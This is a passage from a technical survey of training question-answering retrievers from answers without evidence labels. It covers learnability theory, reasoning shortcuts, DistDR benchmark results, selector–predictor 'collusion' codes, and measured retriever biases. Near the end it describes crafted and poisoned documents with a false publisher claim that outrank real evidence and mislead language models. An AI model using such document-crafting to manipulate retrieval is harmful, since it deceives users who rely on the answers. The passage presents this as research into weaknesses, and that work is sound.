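Training pools many thousands of questions, and unrelated coincidences may cancel out. Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, worked out when this is enough. In their setting, each input has a hidden label, and the learner sees only a signal that depends on it. One of their examples has three hidden labels and a signal with two values. The first value appears 10% of the time under one label, 50% under another and 90% under the third. A single observation can't identify the label, but a learner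 who knows these rates can work it out from how often each value appears with inputs of the same kind.

The condition, called separation, requires that for every input, any two labels the learner might confuse produce signal distributions that differ by at least some minimum gap. The guaranteed error is inversely proportional to this gap and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples. If the gap halves, the learner needs about four times as many examples for the same guarantee, so it can still learn something from yes-or-no answers, but slowly.

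In a special case that resembles answer matching, the learner sees a set of candidate labels that usually includes the right one. It can learn if the right label is in the set more often than any particular wrong one. Stray occurrences of "seven" meet this condition, because different irrelevant passages contain the answer each time. Cast lists may not, because a cast list contains the right actor for almost any question about who plays a character. The learner therefore won't discover from more questions of this type that the list fails to name the role.

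Learning also requires some prior knowledge of how labels produce signals. If any relationship is allowed, a wrong label combined with a wrong relationship can predict the signal as well as the truth does. This is a serious problem for retrieval, because the reader, which turns a passage into an answer, is usually being trained too. For example, a retriever that wrongly returns the passage about food taxes and a reader that wrongly picks the number nearest "Alabama" together produce the correct answer, "seven".

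Wang and colleagues show that two signals together separate a pair of labels only if one of them does so alone, unless the learner knows how the two are related. For example, two annotators with unknown error rates may each be useless alone but enough together if the learner knows that the first is more accurate by some minimum margin.

*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (November 2026) considers readers trained on data in which each question appears with a single document. For any model that answers these questions by reading the documents, another model can give identical answers from the questions alone, so both have the same training loss. Pairing each question with two documents that give different answers removes this equivalence. A model that ignores the documents and always gives the same answer to a question is then right for at most one document in each pair. Even if it spreads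 its probability over both answers, its average loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69.

The proof covers only the training questions. A model that had memorized their answers would be easy to detect because it would fail on new questions, but a model with broad factual knowledge stored in its parameters could answer those too without reading the evidence.

### Chains of evidence

The first passage for a multi-hop question, such as the page on Sang-Wook Cheong, usually lacks the answer, so training can credit it only through what the system finds next. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the whole chain of passages as one hidden variable. Their system, DistDR, sorts candidate chains by whether they contain the answer, then keeps only those from which its reader model answers correctly.

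A good first passage earns little credit until the second search is already fairly reliable. Suppose the reader gives "New Jersey" a probability of 0.9 with the Rutgers passage and 0.02 without it. If the second search finds that passage half the time after starting from Cheong's page, the chance of a right answer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46. This is 23 times the chance after a first passage from which the second search never finds it. If the second search succeeds only 2% of the time from Cheong's page, the chance is about 0.04, or about twice as high.

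Judging whole chains also lets errors through. A chain that starts with the wrong person but ends at the Rutgers passage contains "New Jersey", and the reader may well give that answer. Both of DistDR's checks then accept the chain, including its useless first passage.

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, analysed problems of this kind, in which one outcome depends on several hidden labels. A standard example is training a network to recognise handwritten digits using only pairs of images and their sums. If a single classifier labels all the images and the rule is known, learning is possible exactly when replacing a digit shared by all the images with any other digit changes the outcome. Sums meet this condition, but exclusive-or, which is 1 when two binary digits differ and 0 when they match, does not, because 0, 0 and 1, 1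 both give 0. A classifier that labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 therefore predicts every outcome correctly but gets every digit wrong, and more data cannot correct it.

Even when the condition holds, the number of examples that guarantees success can grow quickly with the number of hidden labels per example. With c possible labels, M hidden labels per example and a tolerated error of ε, the main factor is c^(2M−2)/ε^M. For ten labels and a 10% error, going from two hidden labels to four multiplies this factor by a million. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer examples are enough for sums because changing any one digit changes the total.

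The condition is stricter when each hidden part has its own classifier, because changing the output of any one classifier must then change the outcome. An example with two digits and a handwritten plus or times sign fails this condition if both digits are 2, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2. The Cheong question fails in a similar way, because the answer stays the same if the system replaces the first passage with an irrelevant one but still reaches the Rutgers passage.

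### Wrong concepts, right labels

The same problem is called a reasoning shortcut in neuro-symbolic AI, where a neural network recognizes concepts in an input and logical rules derive a label from them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights makes the right decision every time, even if the training images cover every combination of red lights and pedestrians. But if the same network is reused in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road.

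Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, which they define as a set of wrong concepts that still reaches the maximum likelihood on the training labels. Better optimization therefore can't remove it. They trace such shortcuts to the rules, the combinations of concepts in the data, the training objective and the network's architecture.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), explains why unlimited data may not help either. If the rules derive the same label from several combinations of concepts, a sufficiently flexible network has several equally good solutions, only one of which is intended. When M combinations lead to one label, they multiply the number of solutions by M^M, which is 4 for two combinations and 3,125 for five.

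Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study whether one can check for shortcuts in advance in systems with explicit rules. In one example, four network outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The rules require only that the first and last digits add up to 3 and that the middle two also add up to 3. Eight assignments that use each digit once satisfy these rules, including the unintended 0, 2, 1, 3.

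Two labels are enough to identify the correct assignment. Once a label shows that the first output means 0, the last must mean 3, which leaves two assignments. A label for the second output decides between them. In general, with k wrong assignments and r possible values for each label, a learner needs at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. It needs at most one label for each output on which the valid assignments disagree, which would be four here.

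Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative assignment is quick to check and proves that a shortcut exists. Proving that none exists can require a very large search, and no known method is fast in every case. They also describe a 2025 result by Bortolotti and colleagues that systems that learn the rules along with the concepts can get both wrong in ways that compensate for each other, like the retriever and reader in the Alabama example.

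These results don't transfer directly to question answering, because several of the assumptions behind them fail there:

| Assumption | Does it hold for retrieval? |
|---|---|
| The correct concepts settle the label | Mostly, apart from wording and ambiguous questions |
| Each input has exactly one correct set of concepts | No, several passages can support an answer |
| The label depends on the input only through the concepts | No, the reader also sees the question and has parametric memory |
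| The rules are correct and fixed | No, if the reader trains along with the retriever |
| The network can learn any mapping | No, a retriever scores passages through a model of their text |

Having several supporting passages is harmless in itself, since any one of them is enough. Parametric memory and a changing reader are more worrying because they add ways for the system to answer correctly without the right evidence. The limits on what a retriever can learn probably help. A network that learns digits from sums starts with no information about which shape is a 3, whereas a pre-trained language model already relates "villain" to "bad guy". Many of the arbitrary solutions in the M^M count are therefore unlikely to arise in retrieval.

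The estimate of how many labels are necessary doesn't apply here either. In Takemura and colleagues' example, one label fixes the meaning of an output wherever it appears, whereas marking one passage as evidence identifies the evidence for only one question, although a model may generalize from it. But the basic argument needs none of the assumptions in the table. If two ways of selecting passages lead to the same answers on all the training questions, a reward based on those answers can't favour the right one.

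### When the selection becomes a code

A selector can also signal the answer through its choice of text, even if that text contains no evidence. Researchers have studied this in rationalization, where a selector picks a few words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The words are supposed to explain the classification, but both components learn only from the correct class labels.

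*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example, in which the selector picks a single comma from every text in one class and a single full stop from every text in the other. The selector infers the class from the full text and encodes it in its choice of punctuation, so the predictor can classify perfectly from that mark alone. This is usually called collusion, but it requires no intention, because training reinforces any code that lets the two components succeed together.

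*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) found a less extreme case when it tested an existing system on reviews of a beer's appearance, most of which begin by describing its colour. The system's selections suggested that it was using some colour words as a code for positive reviews and others for negative ones. The system was also less accurate than a predictor that read the full reviews (76.4% against 82.3%).

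Chang and colleagues' remedy relies on evidence being harder than a code to reproduce from texts of the opposite class. They add a second selector, which is trained to produce selections from those texts that look the same as the first selector's. Both classes contain commas, so the second selector can easily copy a comma. Words that are common in one class and rare in the other are harder to copy, so the first selector does better by choosing them.

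*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that such codes can arise even from clean data, in which punctuation has nothing to do with the class. A pattern that is independent of the label in the original texts can still be correlated with it in the selected snippets, because the selector's choices determine when the pattern appears. If the selector happens to pick full stops slightly more often from positive reviews, the predictor can start to treat them as a positive sign. Its feedback then trains the selector to pick them from positive reviews even more often.

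They also tested a selector that picked about 10% of each beer review at random. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on the training set. The snippets contained little information about the label, since a predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right on the same snippets. The first predictor did poorly on validation data, so much of its success was ordinary overfitting, which a held-out test can detect. A code like the comma and full stop is harder to catch, because the selector also runs on the test texts and would encode their classes too.

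None of these experiments used a retriever, and there are reasons to expect less collusion in open-domain question answering. In rationalization, the selector reads the whole text that determines the class. A standard dense retriever encodes the question separately from the passages, so it would have to predict an answer from the question to signal that answer through its choice of passages. This is feasible for yes or no, but much harder for an unusual name. When Asai and colleagues' baseline reader was right on Natural Questions, 99.5% of its answers appeared word for word in the retrieved passages. Collusion would not require the answer to appear there, although its presence doesn't prove that it came from a passage that supports it.

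### Conditions that favour learning from answers

Distinctive answers help most because they keep the coincidence rate low. With three supporting passages among 100, the rate has to be below about 3% for most matches to be correct. Redundant evidence also helps. At a coincidence rate of 5%, going from three supporting passages to ten raises the share of correct matches from 38% to 69%.

The answer should also depend on which passage the reader gets. Questions that the reader can't answer from memory are best for this, especially if the same question appears with different passages that give different answers. Otherwise, as *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* shows, a reader that ignores the passages fits the training data as well as one that uses them.

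A reader whose behaviour is known leaves less room for compensating errors. In a 2023 study, for example, Wang and colleagues trained digit classifiers on weighted sums of digits. Accuracy was above 98% even with ten digits per sum when the systems were given the weights, but when they had to learn the weights too, the best of those tested reached only 51% with four digits. Part of the drop came from approximations that kept the computation manageable.

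Training also has to start from better than chance. Lee and colleagues found it impractical to learn retrieval from scratch, and the theory has a similar requirement. If one classifier is always given a 1 and another is always given a 7, and they label these as 7 and 1, the sum is still 8 and doesn't reveal the mistake. The theorem for several classifiers excludes this case by assuming that none of them is completely wrong. In the experiments with unknown weights, training first on 16 labelled digits raised the best accuracy with four digits from 51% to 78%, while training on those 16 labels alone gave 58%.

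Finally, short chains of passages are easier to learn from answers alone than long ones. A single passage that contains a distinctive answer can receive credit directly. Earlier passages in a chain receive credit only when the later searches succeed, and only if skipping those passages would make the system less likely to reach the answer.

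## How close does answer-only training come to evidence labels?

Retrievers trained from answers usually come within a point or two of retrievers trained on gold evidence when only the source of the training evidence differs. The most detailed case is DistDR, which Zhao and colleagues tested on HotpotQA questions that require two passages. These questions are hard for answer-only supervision because the first of the two passages often doesn't contain the answer.

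### How DistDR makes its own labels

DistDR starts with a weak retriever and repeats the following steps on the training questions:

1. Search the corpus with the current retriever and keep the highest-scoring chains of passages.
2. Count a chain as positive if it contains the answer string and as negative if it does not.
3. Run the current reader on each positive chain, and drop the chain if the reader's most likely answer is wrong.
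4. Retrain the retriever and the reader, using the highest-scoring chain that remains as the positive example.
5. Return to step 1 with the new models.

Keeping only the top chain makes this a form of hard EM. Step 3 is meant to remove spurious evidence. The first round has no reader yet, so it skips step 3 and trains a reader on whatever the retriever found.

The negatives also change each round. They are chains that lack the answer but rank highly with the current retriever, so they become harder to reject as the retriever improves. On HotpotQA, training ran for eight rounds and stopped helping after about five. Over those rounds, DistDR found usable evidence for more of the training questions, and more of that evidence matched the gold annotation.

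### The scores

Zhao and colleagues compared DistDR with MDR (Multi-hop Dense Retrieval) and BeamDR, two systems that search in almost the same way but train on gold evidence. Much the same team had described BeamDR earlier that year (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-Step Reasoning Over Unstructured Text with Beam Dense Retrieval*). The table gives the percentage of 5,918 development questions for which the top ten chains contained the answer string, at least one gold passage, or both gold passages (chain recall).

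| System | Training evidence | Answer | One gold passage | Both (chain recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | None | 60.7 | 90.8 | 35.8 |
| MDR | Gold | 85.2 | 89.3 | 75.3 |
| BeamDR | Gold | 84.9 | 91.1 | 73.6 |
| DistDR | Chains from TF-IDF | 55.6 | 52.3 | 22.3 |
| DistDR | Chains from its own retriever | 86.2 | 92.2 | 75.1 |

With this many questions, sampling error is about one point either way, so DistDR and MDR are effectively tied. Chain recall requires retrieving the annotated passages, so other passages that happen to contain the answer don't inflate it.

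The version trained on TF-IDF chains did worse than TF-IDF itself. TF-IDF usually misses the second passage, so its chains are poor examples of how to find that passage. Answers alone were therefore enough only when the retriever could improve its own training data.

After the reader reranked the results, the labelled system, BeamDR, kept a small lead over DistDR. Its chain recall was 83.0, compared with 81.7 for DistDR, and its exact match was 52.6, compared with 51.6.

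On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, the gap in final answers was wider. In the table below, DPR is Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever, and ANCE has the same architecture but updates its negatives during training. The retrieval columns give answer recall.

| System | Training evidence | Top passage | Top 20 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Gold | 46.3 | 78.4 | 41.5 |
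| ANCE | Gold | 50.9 | 81.9 | 46.0 |
| DPR | Answer matching on BM25 results | 45.2 | 78.2 | 37.9 |
| ANCE | Answer matching on BM25 results | 45.7 | 79.1 | 38.3 |
| DistDR | Chosen by its own retriever | 50.4 | 80.1 | 40.5 |

DistDR's top passage contained the answer almost as often as the best labelled system's did, but its exact-match score was 5.5 points lower. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how DPR's training data were prepared. Passage matching failed for a quarter of the training questions, so the labelled retrievers were trained without them, whereas the labelled readers used the annotated passages directly and kept all the questions. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it. A reader that learns partly from spurious evidence might also be less accurate, and these scores don't show how much each cause contributed.

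The lower rows suggest that DistDR did better than the other systems without labels because it chose new positives as well as new negatives. ANCE refreshed its negatives but kept the positives that BM25 had chosen, which raised the top-passage score by only half a point over DPR. DistDR scored almost five points higher than ANCE.

### Which steps mattered

Training failed completely without answer matching in step 2. Removing only the reader's check in step 3 lowered chain recall on HotpotQA from 75.1 to 72.1, as did picking a positive at random from the top candidates instead of taking the best one.

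The largest drop, to a chain recall of 53.1, came when the researchers kept only the training examples whose evidence matched the gold annotation. They conclude that the evidence that didn't match was a useful signal and not just noise.

That is probably true of some of it, but the restriction also removed many questions. It would discard about a third of the examples even at the end of ordinary training, and more in the early rounds, when the retriever finds less of the gold evidence. The questions that remain are the ones the retriever already handles well. BeamDR, which had gold evidence for its training questions from the start, scored 73.6. So the 53.1 may be due more to the missing questions than to any advantage of unannotated evidence over gold.

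### The evidence behind the scores

In the last round, about 65% of the evidence that DistDR chose for its training questions matched the gold annotation. Zhao and colleagues read 50 of the mismatches and sorted them into three groups:

| What DistDR had found | Share of mismatches | Implied share of all training evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One passage was enough to answer | 38% | 13% |
| A valid alternative chain | 28% | 10% |
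| Wrong evidence | 34% | 12% |

The last column is each share multiplied by the 35% of evidence that didn't match. The 12% estimate is rough. With only 50 cases, the 34% could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%, which would put wrong evidence at 8% to 17% of the total. The estimate also assumes that every match with the annotation is correct.

A single annotated chain can omit other valid routes to the answer. For example, one question asks which director adapted Stephen King's *The Mist* and *The Green Mile*. The annotated chain reaches Frank Darabont through *The Mist*, while DistDR reached him through *The Green Mile*. Chain recall doesn't count such alternative routes, so it somewhat understates how often DistDR finds adequate evidence.

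The 13% of cases in the top row can still train the retriever badly. For example, one question is which 1963 event in São Paulo the hurdler Jo Ann Terry won at. Her page gives the answer, the Pan American Games, so the reader needs only that passage. DistDR's chain also has a second passage, about Jovem Pan, a radio station in São Paulo. This chain doesn't teach the reader anything false, but it trains the retriever to follow a passage about a hurdler with one about a radio station. If most of the single-passage cases include a similarly irrelevant passage, up to a quarter of the training chains contain a passage that doesn't belong.

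DistDR answered the Nassau County question from pages on a Zimbabwean university and an unrelated high school, which shows how wrong evidence can pass the reader's check. The right pages were those for Guwe Secondary School in Zimbabwe and its sister school, Carle Place High School. Nassau was the only county in the text DistDR found, so the reader gave it high confidence and the chain passed step 3. According to Zhao and colleagues, wrong evidence often occurred because the passages contained only one phrase of the type the question asked for. The check can remove a passage only if it contains other candidates besides the answer.

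A retriever trained on this evidence can match one trained on gold labels, likely in part because the errors differ from question to question. A radio station retrieved for one question and a high school for another don't form a consistent pattern for the retriever to learn, while the correct chains do. Gold labels also have a drawback, since training on one annotated chain can lower the scores of valid alternatives. The DistDR experiments don't test either explanation directly.

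### What the comparison left out

DistDR's HotpotQA experiments used only bridge questions. Zhao and colleagues dropped the comparison questions, which ask about a property of two named things, because a "yes" or "no" can't be matched to a passage. Dropping them didn't make retrieval look easier, since BeamDR found both gold passages for 73.6% of bridge questions but 79.2% of all questions in the full development set. However, the answers to comparison questions help least in finding evidence, and the tie with MDR was shown only for bridge questions.

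The retriever's starting point also complicates the comparison. For HotpotQA, DistDR began with a dense retriever already trained on Natural Questions. Zhao and colleagues say this initialization used no evidence labels, but they don't describe how the retriever was trained. For their Natural Questions experiment, they specify that they started from a version of DPR trained by answer matching, whereas the standard DPR for that dataset was trained on gold passages.

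If the HotpotQA run started from the standard version, it benefited indirectly from evidence labels, though only for single-passage questions from another dataset. The benefit was probably small, because the two versions of DPR differ by about one point in how often their top passage contains the answer. Either way, DistDR started with a retriever that could already search.

### Changing only the labels

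Karpukhin and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on Natural Questions, training the same retriever once on gold passages and once on answer-matched ones. They found the answer-matched passages by querying BM25 with the question and answer together. On the development questions, the top 20 passages contained the answer 78.1% of the time with gold training and 77.1% with answer matching. For the top passage alone, the figures were 44.9% and 43.9%. These figures measure only whether the retrieved passages contain the answer, so they could miss a decline in the quality of the evidence.

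Khattab and colleagues trained the retriever ColBERT by repeating the cycle of retrieving, matching answers and retraining, without a reader to filter the matches. ColBERT keeps a vector for each word of a passage instead of one for the whole passage. To keep a retriever from repeating what it had memorized, they used it to collect evidence only for questions it hadn't trained on. On Natural Questions, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 82.9% of test questions after the first round, 85.0% after the second and 85.3% after the third. The best version of DPR, trained with gold evidence, reached 79.4%.

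Most of that lead came from the architecture. A retriever with one vector per passage, trained on the same kind of answer-matched BM25 results, scored 78.3%, nearly the same as the basic gold-trained DPR. The gain from the third round was not statistically significant, and exact match on the development questions fell from 48.6 to 47.9.

The closest recent equivalent of Karpukhin and colleagues' test is by Hu and Ji (2026), in *S2LMR*, published in November. Their retriever selects one passage at a time and adds it to the question before selecting the next. To train it without evidence labels, they gave a language model, Qwen3-8B, the question, the correct answer and the numbered passages, and asked it to list the passages needed to derive the answer. The result on HotpotQA was as follows:

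| Training labels | Questions with exactly the right passages |
|---|---|
| None (the encoder before training) | 65% |
| Chosen by Qwen3-8B from the answer | 88% |
| Gold | 90% |

Training from answers thus added 23 of the 25 points that training on gold labels added. The language model had identified both gold paragraphs for only 77% of the training questions, so the retriever agreed with the annotators more often than its training labels did. The retriever evidently didn't learn some of the labelling errors, although part of the difference may arise because the labels were checked on training questions and the retriever on development questions.

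This shouldn't be read as a repeat of DistDR's result, for two reasons. Each question came with only one or two thousand tokens of text, so the retriever chose among a few paragraphs instead of searching a whole corpus. The method also uses Qwen3-8B, which can judge whether a paragraph is relevant and not just whether it contains the answer string, so it uses much more than the answer even though it needs no annotators.

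In several of these studies, the choice of negative examples mattered far more than the source of the positives. BeamDR found both gold passages for 64.1% of questions when its negatives came from TF-IDF, and for 79.2% when they were its own current mistakes. In Karpukhin and colleagues' experiments, adding one misleading BM25 passage per question raised top-20 answer recall from 70.8% to 77.3%. On Hu and Ji's synthetic task, which hides three related facts in a long document, success fell from 99% to 28% when the negatives came from other questions instead of the same document. Comparisons between labelled and unlabelled systems can therefore mislead if the systems also differ in their negatives.

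### When answers appear to beat labels

Two papers from 2025 report that training from answers did better than training on gold evidence. Both comparisons changed more than the labels.

*ReSCORE* (2025) trains a retriever inside a system that searches up to six times, rewriting the query after each search. A language model scores every passage d for a question q with answer a by

P(q, a | d) = P(q | d) · P(a | q, d)

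The first factor measures how well the passage predicts the question, and is low for passages on other topics. The second measures how well the passage and question together predict the answer. The retriever then learns to give passages probabilities in proportion to these scores. The table compares the evidence coverage from this method with that from training on gold labels, using eight passages per search. 2WikiMultihopQA is another multi-hop dataset.

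| Dataset | Labels | Coverage, first search | Coverage, all searches | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Gold | 46.7 | 54.8 | 15.8 |
| MuSiQue | From answers | 46.8 | 65.2 | 23.4 |
| HotpotQA | Gold | 48.7 | 52.7 | 45.2 |
| HotpotQA | From answers | 46.6 | 72.4 | 47.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Gold | 48.5 | 61.7 | 37.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | From answers | 51.2 | 88.0 | 50.0 |

The gold-trained retriever learned in a single step, with the original question as the query and all the gold passages as targets. For a question about the first president of the country where Billie Eilish's favourite food originated, this pulls the query toward pages on Eilish, avocados and Mexican presidents at once. The answer-trained retriever was trained on the rewritten queries it would receive in use. After one search the two were within three points of each other, and nearly all of the difference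 appeared in later searches. A fairer comparison would train the gold retriever on one gold passage per step, as BeamDR does. The experiment provides good evidence for training step by step, but little evidence about whether answers make better labels than gold passages.

*ReSCORE* also tested what the answer contributes by itself. Contriever, an existing dense retriever, supplied 100 passages for each question, and the language model reordered them. On HotpotQA, the top eight passages in Contriever's order covered 61.7% of the gold evidence. Coverage fell to 42.8% when the passages were ordered by the probability of the answer alone, but rose to 65.9% with the probability of the question alone and to 68.3% with both. For example, one question asked when the studio behind *Toy Story* released its first feature after Disney bought it. A page on the 2006 FIFA World Cup scored higher than the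 gold passages because it contained the right answer, "2006". Ordering by the answer alone discards the retriever's estimate of relevance, which the marginal likelihood and DistDR retain.

*CLaRa* (2025) compresses documents into short sequences of vectors and trains its ranker using only the loss on the generated answer. On HotpotQA, its top five documents included 96.2% of the gold documents, compared with 85.9% for BGE-Reranker, a separate model trained with relevance labels. *CLaRa* also did better than a version of the same ranker trained on annotated documents. But that version started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint, and training without labels also produced worse rankings from that checkpoint, so the starting point could explain some of the difference.

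The ranking test also guaranteed that the gold documents were among the candidates, so it doesn't measure how well the system would find them in a large corpus. Answer accuracy depends heavily on having those documents. With the same compression and starting checkpoint, exact match on HotpotQA was 64.8% when the researchers added the gold documents to the 20 retrieved ones and 29.5% when they didn't.

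## What do retrievers match instead of relevance?

A passage that answers a question usually also repeats the question's names and wording, so a retriever can find the gold passages by matching words, without learning to recognise an answer. Scores such as answer recall and evidence coverage don't show whether the retriever relied on matching words or recognising answers. To find out, researchers have to build cases in which one passage contains the question's words and another contains the answer.

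### How training rewards matching words

DPR, the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, learns from a question q, a positive passage p⁺ and a set of negative passages p⁻. Training minimizes

L = −log [ exp sim(q, p⁺) / (exp sim(q, p⁺) + Σ exp sim(q, p⁻)) ]

The loss falls whenever the positive's score rises relative to the negatives' scores, so any feature that separates them is useful. Many of DPR's negatives are the positive passages of the other questions in a batch of 128. If a question asks where the 8th Dalai Lama was born, for example, nearly all of these negatives will be about something else, so the words "Dalai Lama" are enough to pick out the positive.

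Karpukhin and colleagues therefore added a harder negative for each question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but lacks the answer string. This passage probably mentions the Dalai Lama too, so the name no longer helps. The retriever could learn to look for wording about births. But if its language model already associates the 8th Dalai Lama with a particular place, it could also look for that place's name, which the negative never contains.

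A retriever learns to rely more on word matching when keyword search also chooses its positive training passages, as BM25 did for DPR on TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC. Like DrQA's overlap rule, keyword search favors passages that repeat the question's wording over those that support the answer in different words.

This effect also appears without keyword-matched positives. *What Are You Token About?* (2022) translated DPR's vectors back into ranked lists of words, using questions from Natural Questions, for which DPR's standard training relies on gold passages. Training moved the words that a question shares with its gold passage much higher in these lists. For 71% of questions, the top word in the question's list appeared in both the question and the passage.

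DPR's rankings also differ greatly from those of keyword search. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) measured the overlap between DPR's and BM25's rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.10 on Natural Questions, 0.08 on SQuAD and 0.17 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.45 to 0.60 for dense retrievers designed to imitate BM25. Shuffling the words in a question made DPR considerably worse but did not affect BM25. TriviaQA has the highest overlap and is the only one of the three datasets whose positives come from BM25. But its questions also differ from the others in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that the labels caused the higher overlap.

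### Documents that differ in one property

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, separated these cues with Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked facts as a subject, a relation and an object. A template turns each fact into a question, such as where Albert Einstein was educated. They kept only questions for which a single sentence in the article contained both the subject and the answer. They then arranged sentences into pairs of documents that differed in one property, with 250 questions per test. In these four tests, both documents contain the answer:

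| Test | Document that scored higher | Document that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| Literal match | Uses the same form of the name as the question | Uses another form of the name |
| Position | Evidence sentence first | Evidence sentence last |
| Length | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence and the rest of the article |
| Repetition | Evidence and two sentences that repeat the name | Evidence and two sentences that don't |

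One question in the literal test, for example, is when "Seyhun" was born. A document that gives the architect's name as "Seyhun" scored higher than an otherwise identical one that gives it as "Houshang Seyhoun."

The main tests covered six retrievers. Contriever learns without labels, by treating two segments of the same document as a matching pair. The others are Dragon+, Dragon-RoBERTa, COCO-DR, RetroMAE and a second version of Contriever, all of which also learned from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with passages marked as relevant. None of the six depended on answer-only supervision, so it can't have caused their biases.

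Fayyaz and colleagues measured each preference between two documents with a paired t statistic, the average difference in their scores divided by its standard error. With 250 questions, a value above 1.97 is statistically significant. When the question used the shortest form of a name, the t statistic for preferring a document with the same form over one with the longest form ranged from 13.3 to 17.2. Dividing these values by the square root of 250 gives an average difference of about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The preference was consistent, but these figures don't measure how far a document would move in a real ranking. Contriever scored 13.3 without labels and 14.3 after training on MS MARCO, so relevance labels hardly changed its reliance on exact names.

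Length and position had similarly strong effects, while repetition had a weaker one. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that retrievers penalize long documents because a retriever compresses each document into one vector, where unrelated sentences dilute the evidence. Preferring a short document is a mistake when it displaces a longer one that has the only evidence, but not necessarily when the short document contains the answer.

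Another test measured the effect of the answer itself by comparing two documents. Both opened with a sentence naming the subject, but only one of those sentences contained the answer. The Dragon retrievers were best at telling the two apart. Contriever trained without relevance labels tended to score the document without the answer higher, so labels clearly helped on this test. Even the retrievers trained with labels often favored the answer less consistently than they favored irrelevant properties.

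Before running these tests, the researchers examined 60 ordinary retrieval failures. They found a long document in 55% of them, a missing answer in 32%, a literal-match problem in 18%, repetition in 10% and position bias in only 3%. The sample is small, but it suggests that an effect can be strong in a controlled test without often causing errors.

### Several cues against the answer

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the cues against the answer. This is one of their pairs, for a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*:

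| Misleading document | Document with the answer |
|---|---|
| The game's title twice, then "Assassin's Creed Unity received mixed reviews upon its release." | Text about Isa, a town in Nigeria, then a sentence naming Ubisoft as the game's publisher, then the same text about Isa again |

The misleading document is short, starts with the game's name and repeats it, but doesn't name the publisher. Every retriever tested chose the document with the answer in fewer than 10% of the 250 pairs. The six main retrievers chose it in between 0.4% and 2.4% of pairs. ColBERTv2, which keeps a vector for each word, chose it in 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever trained partly on synthetic questions that require reasoning, chose it in 8.0%.

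The test shows that the combined cues can outweigh the presence of the answer almost every time, which matters if someone writes documents to exploit them. These error rates don't apply to ordinary search, because few real documents put a sentence about a video game in the middle of a description of a Nigerian town, and splitting documents into passages would often separate the two.

The researchers tested how such documents affect answers by giving them to two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With the evidence document, the models answered 93.6% and 88.0% of the questions correctly. With the misleading document, they were slightly less accurate than with no document, because they sometimes replied that the text didn't contain the information.

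A third document added the false statement that Electronic Arts had published the game. Five of the six main retrievers ranked this poisoned document above the evidence in every pair, and the unsupervised Contriever did so in 98.8% of them. Giving it to the language models lowered accuracy by 34% compared with giving them no document. Part of that drop comes from the prompt, which told the models to answer from the supplied document, so a model that repeated "Electronic Arts" was following its instructions.

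### Correct labels can teach a position

Position bias shows how a cue can enter training even when every label is right. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained four retrievers from each of eight pretrained language models that had no earlier retrieval training. A language model wrote questions that only the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article could answer, and three other models checked them. For each pretrained model, one retriever trained only on questions about beginnings, one on middles, one on ends, and one on an even mixture, with about 41,000 examples each.

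All eight models learned to favour the position in their training data. The scores below are for the version built on Qwen3-0.6B. They measure how near the top of the first ten results the right passage appears, with a maximum of 1:

| Training questions | Evidence near the start | Evidence late in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| About beginnings | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| About ends | 0.415 | 0.702 |

Training on the even mixture reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87% relative to the most biased version. Some models kept traces of their original tendencies, so Yu and colleagues don't rule out a role for architecture.

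This shortcut arises in the same way as word matching in DPR. If the evidence always comes first in positive passages, a feature that responds to early text helps separate them from negatives. Relevant text in MS MARCO is concentrated near the start of documents, so training on that dataset probably contributed to the position bias that Fayyaz and colleagues measured. Answer matching would produce the same pattern with any corpus whose articles state the main facts first.

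A high score on HotpotQA can partly reflect this bias toward opening sentences, because its evidence also tends to come early in the passages. Retrievers trained on beginnings averaged 0.338 there, compared with 0.284 for those trained on the even mixture. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the retrievers trained on the even mixture did better, with 0.393 against 0.351.

### Searching for the expected answer

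With only 1,000 training examples, DPR found the answer string more often than BM25 on Natural Questions. Much of its ability must therefore come from the language model it started from, whose weights also hold facts. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested whether retrievers use these facts to search for an expected answer instead of evidence.

One of their questions asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy. The expected answer is India, and the researchers picked Bulgaria as an alternative of the same type. They compared two pairs of sentences:

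| Contrast | With the expected answer | With the alternative |
|---|---|---|
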